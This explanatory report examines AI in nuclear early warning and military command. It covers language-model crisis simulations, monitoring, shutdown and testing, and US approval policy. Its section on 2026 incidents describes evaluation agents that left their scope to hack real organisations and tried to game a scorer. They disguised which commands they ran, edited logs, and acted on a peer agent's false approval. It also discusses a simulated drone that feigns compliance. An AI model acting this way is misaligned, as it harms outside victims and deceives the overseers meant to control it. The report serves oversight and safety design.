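Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains every signal that a real attack would produce. This depends on where the false data enters. The officers' main contribution was to check sensors that the tape had not affected. An AI system with its own connection to those sensors might also have detected the mismatch, but one that received only the corrupted data could not have.

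On 26 September 1983, the new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not fully trust the new system and that he expected a real American first strike to use far more than five missiles, an expectation that no sensor could have given him. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of missile engines.

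People can also be wrong to overrule a machine, so these cases do not justify doing so as a general rule. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. They had the same freedom to disbelieve a machine that made Petrov's decision possible.

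### How much an alarm should count

A short calculation supports Petrov's caution. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

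or about 1%. On these figures, a false alarm happens about once in 27 years and a real attack about once in 2,700 years, so there are about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Someone who hears that the system is "99% reliable" may easily assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be real, which would be wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 10,000, an alarm from the same system has about a 50% chance of being real. At one in 1,000, that rises to about 91%. Nobody can measure these probabilities, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. The estimates come from political judgement, and an AI model that sees only sensor data cannot form them. Human judgement is not necessarily better, because a leader convinced that war is coming will find even a false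 alarm persuasive.

A second, equally accurate warning system can help a great deal if its errors are fully independent of the first's. If both report an attack on the same day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 99%. But if one in ten of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the chance rises to only about 9%.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

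Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. In 2003, errors in the automated systems that Patriot air-defence batteries used to tell friends from enemies contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators' established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

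Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

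Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI system, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this overconfidence.

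Changing an answer was not always a mistake, however, because the advice was sometimes right. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so many of them had good reason to listen to someone else. The switching rates are therefore a better measure of the advice's influence than of how often people trusted it wrongly.

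Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad. In easier rounds, participants could check the AI system's advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public.

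Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers counted such rejections in about 45% of the easier rounds in each group, though some people may have been confident in their first answer.

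Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources. This suggests that military users may pay attention to evidence about a system's reliability. Training is a plausible explanation, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets had also volunteered, knew more about AI and did better at the practice task. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI knowledge and practice performance.

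Neither experiment comes close to the pressure of a nuclear warning. The advice in them was also often wrong, whereas a real warning system might be right every day for years, and that might make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. An operator who has never seen the system fail has little reason to check it, and on the figures above, the first false alarm might come after 27 years.

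The experiments could not measure the errors people make when a machine gives no alert. They also tested individuals, while armed forces follow procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the orders. Better training for an officer with 30 seconds to decide would not correct it.

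### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the King's College London simulations behind the much-quoted figure of 95% nuclear use. In 21 games, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

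The available actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, and the opponent would not know the change was unintended.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Full nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, which the program's simulated accidents turned into full nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when they were losing badly.

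In games against other models, GPT-5.2 usually avoided nuclear weapons when there was no deadline, and it won none of those games. When the scenario had a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious. The difference matters for warning systems because a leader facing incoming missiles always has a deadline.

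The simulations do not show how likely these models are to recommend nuclear war to a real government. The rules rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models may have been following those incentives. Payne also told them to play particular leaders, one of whom was unpredictable and willing to take high risks. No humans played the same games, so nobody knows whether they would have been more restrained. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to firmly establish all his findings, and developers have since released newer models.

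Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for single decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the state seeking advice. Each model answered each version of each scenario five times, choosing from a fixed list of responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9%, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

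These figures look very different from Payne's 95%, partly because a game gives models many chances to use nuclear weapons. If two players each had a 2% chance of using them on each turn, and their choices were independent, at least one would do so in about 45% of 15-turn games. The rest of the difference could come from the rules, the roles or the way each side's escalation provoked the other. Neither figure predicts what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

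A leader who relied on such advice might also find it inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues repeated an escalation question from the benchmark, changing only the order of the possible answers, a model gave the same answer all five times in just 43% of cases. The advice also depended on which country was asking. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when they were advising North Korea. These differences between countries could be strategically sensible, but the study was not designed to assess whether they were.

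Even the language in which a model reasons can change its recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that could not retaliate. He set up the problem so that launching guaranteed victory, and he did not mention civilians. In a scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of trials in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write out all analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%, but when he added one to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%.

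Five of the other models recommended launching in most trials in every language. But Touchent presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model that plays to win a game might respond differently to an official who asks for advice about real people, or might refuse the official's question but answer it when the crisis is described as a game. The test is better evidence that wording strongly affects models' answers than that any of them favours nuclear war.

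These studies test what models choose or recommend, not how their advice affects a human leader. Jensen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the comparison does not show what experts would do after reading a model's advice. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same crisis, providing AI advice to only one group and comparing their decisions. The aircraft experiments used this kind of method on a much simpler problem.

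The crisis studies are still relevant when a leader chooses from a list of options that AI has filtered. If a model that never picked a concession in Payne's games prepared that list, the list might contain no way to back down. Even a leader fully alert to automation bias could fail to notice that the option was missing.

### The case for using AI in warning

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that it could give leaders more time and catch false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that satellites and radars produce more data than analysts may be able to process in a crisis. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Other proposals would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look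 for unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

Suppose that such software removed nine out of ten false alarms without missing any more real attacks. In the earlier calculation, false alarms would then happen about once in 270 years instead of once in 27. That would be a large gain in safety, because each false alarm could lead to disaster. Yet the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 1% to 9%, and operators who knew that the software had removed most false alarms might trust the remaining ones too much.

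Lin offers several tests for whether a use of AI is relatively safe, including whether people have time to review the output, can check it against known facts, and can carry on without the system if it fails. The output of software that recognises missiles can be checked against known facts because states launch many missiles, but this is not possible for software that judges whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war, because there are no examples to learn from. Agahi also sees this as the main limit, since recognising an attack requires understanding the political and military situation.

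AI could also strengthen human control outside the warning centre. Lin suggests using it to screen the large amounts of information that the American Personnel Reliability Program receives about people who work with nuclear weapons, and flag cases for human review. Reviewers would usually have time to investigate before acting, so mistakes would be easier to correct than in a warning centre.

The claim that AI would give leaders more time to decide is weaker. Faster analysis cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon, so some of the delay in confirming an attack would remain. Armed forces may also use the time they save to act sooner. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that once took hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short period. A government that wanted AI to lengthen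 deliberation about nuclear weapons would have to guard against this, for example by requiring warning staff to use the saved minutes for a separate check.

On 28 February 2026, a strike in the same war hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites it as a warning about relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. Bad intelligence can also mislead targeting staff who do not use AI, but a faster process leaves less time to discover the error.

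A government could give its leaders much more time to decide by changing its forces than by improving its software. Leaders feel pressure to launch on warning mainly because an attack could destroy missiles in their silos. Lin notes that a country without such missiles would not face that pressure, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a leader who relied on them could wait to see whether a reported attack was real. AI that helped an enemy locate submarines would shorten that time.

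On the present evidence, AI is a reasonable aid for identifying missiles and finding faulty sensors, provided that operators can still see the original readings. That evidence is limited, because Agahi's examples are proposals and development projects, and she gives no error rates for systems in service. The case for letting a language model recommend a nuclear response is much weaker. A leader would need to know whether the model would give the same recommendation if asked again, and in Jensen and colleagues' tests it often did not.

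## Technical limits on what a military AI system can do

People can stop an AI system's mistake only if they see it before it takes effect. An agent that repairs networks or searches them for intruders may act many times a minute, too often for anyone to approve each step. Engineers therefore also try to limit what the system can do, whatever its operators ask.

### Separation from the launch system

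The simplest limit is an air gap, which means that no cable or radio link connects the AI system to the equipment that launches weapons. This keeps a rogue AI system, or an intruder who has taken one over, from sending commands directly to that equipment. But an officer who reads a false assessment on the AI system's screen can still bring the error into a launch decision.

Air gaps are also hard to maintain. Technicians bring in software updates and spare parts, and someone may add a temporary connection and forget to remove it. A state cannot seal off its launch equipment completely, because positive control requires that orders can reach it. Indirect routes are even harder to find in a network as large as American NC3. General Anthony Cotton, while head of US Strategic Command, called for research into the unintended pathways that AI could open into nuclear decisions, according to the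 Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

A one-way data link, or data diode, lets information travel in only one direction. One common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no hardware for sending anything back. Such a link from a missile force to an AI maintenance system would let the system read fault reports but not send anything to the missiles.

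The protection a one-way link gives depends on its direction. If an AI system sits between the warning satellites and a command centre, and data can flow only towards the command centre, the system cannot tamper with the satellites. But any false assessments it makes would still reach the commanders, because they travel in the permitted direction. The commanders' computers also could not ask for a lost message to be sent again, which is a serious drawback for anything as urgent as a missile warning.

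### Narrow permissions and authenticated commands

Many useful agents need some access to the systems they work on, but the principle of least privilege limits each user or program to the access its current task requires. In the earlier example, the agent repairing a military network could not have shut down the relay if its account had lacked control over relays that serve missile crews.

Someone has to predict what a task will require before limiting an AI agent's permissions to match. Wartime damage is unpredictable, so an agent with very narrow permissions may be unable to repair it. Its operators may then widen the permissions in a hurry and forget to narrow them again.

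Individually harmless permissions can also add up to a dangerous result. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" to deal with this. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (impossible to undo). The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must stop and ask for permission to continue.

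With a budget of 5, an agent would have to stop after 50 actions that each scored 0.1. But the same budget would allow several actions that each scored 1, such as Sahoo's example of transmitting authorisation to release a weapon. A budget is a sensible way to control the accumulation of small effects, but a ban or a separate approval each time would be safer for the gravest actions.

Authenticated commands guard against impostors. The sender attaches a code that only someone with the right secret key can produce, and the receiving equipment rejects any command without a valid code. A drone would therefore reject false orders from an enemy who had broken into its radio link, but it would still accept orders from an enemy who had stolen the key, or foolish orders from an authorised person.

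Agents built on language models create a further difficulty because they receive both instructions and information as text. Sahoo points out that an enemy could leave an authentic order untouched and plant false intelligence that changes how the agent interprets it. An agent may also accept permission from someone who has no right to give it, so the equipment that carries out an action should check the authorisation code itself rather than rely on the agent to determine whether it has approval.

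### Agents that left their authorised scope in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. None of these agents was being used by a military, but the cases are the best public evidence of how some of these limits work in practice.

The largest case began in July at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

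METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to an estimate in Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title by one of the investigators.

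Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete legitimately. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their results.

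Some agents refused to take part because, in their written reasoning, they recognised the activity as hacking. Another stopped over the same doubt, but resumed after a different agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and the other two each affected a different one.

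These agents could reach real systems without breaking out of their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models continued after it had recognised a target as real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

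In a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute tested seven models with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off. The worst action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

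METR had already documented dozens of incidents beyond these three, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

These counts cannot predict how often a military agent would exceed its scope. The testers told the agents to attack something and deliberately left off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. A military agent might have better safeguards than the test agents did, but an armed force that wanted an agent for offensive cyber operations would also have to remove some of the safeguards against hacking.

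The mistakes people made are more likely to carry over to military use. Anthropic and its testing firm each misunderstood whether a network was isolated, and a military command and its contractor could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic thinks the agents would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Agents will face impossible tasks in war too. An agent ordered to restore a destroyed communications link might try increasingly drastic methods unless its designers had given it an acceptable way to report failure.

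### Logs and monitors

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a record visible. In one design, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An intruder could rewrite every later entry to match, so the owner keeps recent fingerprints on a separate machine that the AI agent cannot reach.

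Logs of this kind prove that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 OpenAI transcripts the investigators examined, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These were small and obvious trials. Agents also changed some logs they could reach, but Greenblatt reports no sign in the transcripts that they altered the master record. An armed force should therefore record actions on the equipment that carries them out, as well as in the agent's own account.

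Logs can prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April, but the company did not start its review until late July. It then found all three within two days. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

Monitoring is supposed to close that gap by checking an agent's behaviour while it runs. OpenAI uses software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and alerts staff to signs of trouble. It had invested heavily in such monitors but was not running them on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

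That estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and using what it learned to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting this behaviour. Recognising a known attack is easier than noticing a new one. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the estimate, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

Better detection would also have achieved little without a better response. One OpenAI team had noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*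 (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is reasonable for a research laboratory, but a faulty missile-warning system could cause harm much sooner.

### When shutdown is dangerous

An armed force can stop an agent by cutting its power, closing its network connections or cancelling its credentials. The mechanism has to be outside the agent's control and needs its own authentication so that an enemy cannot use it. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Switching off the model then would have left the software online.

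With many weapons, the safe response to a fault is to do nothing. A missile that stays in its silo, for example, causes no immediate harm. A ship's automated defences are different, because switching them off during an attack could allow the ship to be sunk.

Suppose a monitor reports that a ship's automated gun is choosing the wrong targets, and that one in ten such reports is correct. If the report is correct and the gun stays on, it will kill 100 people on other craft. If the report is wrong and the crew switches the gun off during an attack, 300 sailors will die. A faulty gun would not have saved the sailors, so switching it off causes no additional deaths.

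If the crew leaves the gun on, an average of 10 people die. If they switch it off, the average is 270 multiplied by the chance of an attack. On a quiet day, when that chance might be one in 1,000, they should switch it off. If the chance is above about 4%, they should leave it on. The right response to the same alert therefore depends on how likely an attack is, and designers cannot choose it in advance without knowing how dangerous the situation will be.

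The conflict is less severe if the crew has an alternative to switching everything off. The gun could go back to simpler software that fires only with an operator's approval. A warning centre could turn off its AI assessment and keep the original satellite and radar readings on the screens. This works only if the armed force maintains the older equipment and staff practise using it, which reduces the savings that made AI attractive.

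An adversary might also trigger the fallback on purpose by making a healthy system look unreliable, so that its owner's safeguards restrict it. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests keeping the trigger points secret and varying them within approved limits. That would make the attack harder to plan, but it might also make it harder for operators to predict when their own system would stop.

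An accidental nuclear launch would be so disastrous that shutting down an AI system connected to nuclear forces should nearly always take priority over keeping it running, provided that leaders have another source of warning. Without one, they could mistake a sudden loss of information during a crisis for the start of an attack.

### What testing can establish

Armed forces test a system before they rely on it, but even a very long run of successes leaves room for rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is

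(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is approximately 3/*n* when *p* is small. Any rate above the bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A system with no failures in 1,000 trials could still fail about once in 330 uses. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

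If each simulated case lasted ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the software working in parallel would finish three million in about three weeks. But the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing nuclear AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because their reactions are part of how the system performs. A warning crew that completed 20 trials a day would need more than 400 years to reach three million. A major software update could make much of the earlier evidence obsolete.

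Anthropic's review shows how easily a smaller test can miss a rare failure. It found six bad runs, about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 5,000 runs would have had about an 81% chance of including none of them. More importantly, four of the six came from one test whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, so the risk under those conditions was much higher than the average.

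The same problem affects tests of how a system performs in a crisis. Suppose that one in 10,000 uses of a system happens during a crisis, and that testers run three million trials in the same proportion. Only 300 of them will simulate a crisis. If the system passes every trial, the testers can claim an overall failure rate below one in a million. But with only 300 crisis trials, the failure rate in crises could still be as high as one in 100. Commanders care most about crises, so testers should simulate them much more often than they occur in real use.

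Even then, testers have to invent the crises, and an adversary will look for situations they did not imagine. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. If they do not, running more of the same trials will not make the estimate reliable.

Advanced models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found agents reasoning about how the scorer would judge them, and Anthropic's agents mistook real systems for simulated ones. An agent that had learned to treat every unusual event as an exercise could be dangerous in a war, where many events would be unlike its training.

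### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that nuclear-armed states should promise human control and also agree on the level of safety they must achieve. They suggest, for example, keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million per year. Each state could decide how to meet this limit, with or without AI.

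The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators originally relied on lists of required safety features, without working out how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study introduced methods for estimating those probabilities, and by 1986 the regulator had set a benchmark of fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

One of these methods, the event tree, starts with a failure and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan's example begins when an AI system produces false threat data. Backup systems might correct the data, or operators might compare it with the original readings. If both safeguards fail, the false threat could lead to a recommendation to strike.

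Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose that false data appears once in ten years, that the backup systems miss it one time in 1,000, and that operators then miss it one time in 100. If a leader would order a launch in one out of ten of the remaining cases, the annual risk is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. This one kind of error would already use up the entire allowance. If operators trusted the system so much that they missed half of the errors that reached them, the risk would rise to one in 200,000 per year, 50 times the ceiling. The multiplication also requires a separate estimate for each safeguard after the previous ones have failed, because shared causes of failure make later failures more likely.

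By the 3/*n* rule, confirming such a low figure from experience would take about 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch. The world has gone about 80 years without one, and that record alone cannot rule out an annual risk of nearly 4%. States would therefore have to rely on estimates for the separate branches of the tree. The branches that involve human behaviour are the hardest to estimate, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their methods are weak there and that states may be unable to calculate the overall risk with confidence.

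They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. More practically, an event tree can compare two designs even when nobody trusts the final number. In the invented example, better training for operators could matter far more than a small improvement in the AI model. But officials might quote the number and forget the guesses behind it, and other states would struggle to check it.

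It is also unclear who should choose the ceiling. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr believed that a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. He also distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk to society of an event that kills many people at once.

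Saltini and Pan's ceiling, a one in ten million chance of accidental launch per year for each nuclear-armed state, looks extremely strict when measured as a risk to each person, but less so when measured as the chance of a launch over a century. If an accidental launch led to a war that killed two billion people, about a quarter of humanity, a state at the ceiling would expose each person to about a one in 40 million chance of dying from it in a given year. Starr's proposed upper limit for nuclear power was one in 10,000. If all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the ceiling, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about one in 11,000. Whether that is acceptable when so many lives are at stake is a political question that engineers have no special authority to answer.

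Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people. They are right that a person and an AI system with the same error rate can make very different errors. But in a warning centre the alternative to software is often a person who also makes mistakes, so refusing the comparison altogether could leave a worse system in place.

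### Scoring human control in real time

A ceiling applies to a system's design, and the quality of control can change during a mission. Sahoo proposes a "Control Quality Score" that software would update continuously. It combines six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of its instructions matches what the operator meant
- how much its behaviour changes when the operator corrects it
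- how closely its assessments agree with the operator's
- how much of its irreversibility budget remains
- how recently the operator confirmed an up-to-date summary of its state
- what share of a group of agents still responds correctly and follows its orders

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so good results on five measures cannot offset a bad one. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Below that, operators check the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 they need explicit approval for each action. Below 0.2, they enter a safe state that their designers defined in advance, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these limits. Operators also send small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands, to test whether the agents still obey.

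Sahoo illustrates the system with an imaginary mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data, three drones accept it, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the supposed target. One drone acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's assessment, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

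The example shows why a yes-or-no answer about human control can be misleading, since the drone that disobeyed its orders had formally accepted them. Sahoo chose all the numbers, so the example does not show that the score works, and he acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. The result is also sensitive to small choices. When the drone makes only 40% of the intended change, he divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6 and gets 0.67. Elsewhere in the same example, he appears to use a target of 1, which would have made the overall score 0.40 instead of 0.58. A score of 0.40 is the threshold at which the agents would need approval for every action.

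Some of the measures also reflect something other than control. An agent that has used half its irreversibility budget cannot score above 0.5, even if it has obeyed every order. An agent that correctly disagrees with a mistaken operator also scores badly. Sahoo would require the agent to defer in that case, unless a fixed safety rule forbids it.

The imaginary commander never believed the false sensor data, so the drones' disagreement with the commander exposed the problem. If the data had also fooled the commander, the drones would have agreed and followed orders to act on the false target, and that part of the score would have stayed close to perfect.

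## Who may approve a military AI system within a state

Officials decide which limits engineers must build into a military AI system and whether it may enter service. In the United States, most of the rules for these decisions are executive policy, which a president or defence secretary can change without Congress. A few are law, and others are bills, which have no force unless Congress passes them. The difference matters most when a lawful authority is tempted to use AI recklessly, because that authority may be able to change the policy that restricts it.

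### From proposal to use under Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It treats semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, as a separate category.

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. Officials and commentators often cite it as requiring a human in the loop, but War on the Rocks points out that no such requirement exists.

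Suppose the Air Force proposes a drone that searches for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without asking an operator. The service must first determine whether the drone needs approval from senior officials. A working group of policy, acquisition, research, testing and legal staff advises on this, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The drone fits neither exemption, so it needs two senior reviews in addition to the checks every American weapon goes through.

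The first review takes place before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the drone. They have to be satisfied that its design allows for human judgement and resists tampering and cyberattack. The drone must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. At this stage, the service needs only a plan for testing all this and a preliminary legal review.

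The second review comes before the drone is fielded, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place in it. The service must show that the drone has passed realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It also needs trained operators, controls they can readily understand, clear procedures for switching the drone on and off, and a full legal review.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive almost all of these requirements in cases of "urgent military need", but not the legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole that the 2023 revision kept from the original.

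It is not known how often the process has stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with lethal force, or the department had waived the review for those that did. The first explanation would have been reassuring at the time, but it would also mean that the process was untested after seven years.

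The directive also covers less than its reputation suggests, since it does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. An AI model that assesses whether a missile attack is under way would therefore not need the six approvals from senior officials that the directive requires for the drone. Nor would an agent that repairs military networks, even if it could shut down a relay that serves missile crews. Such systems still go through ordinary procurement and testing, but nobody at the top of the department has to approve them on account of how they might affect nuclear decisions.

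### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. It told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the procedure above, which comes from the 2023 text, may be out of date. Since 2023 a statute has required the defence secretary to notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, but it doesn't give Congress a chance to approve them.

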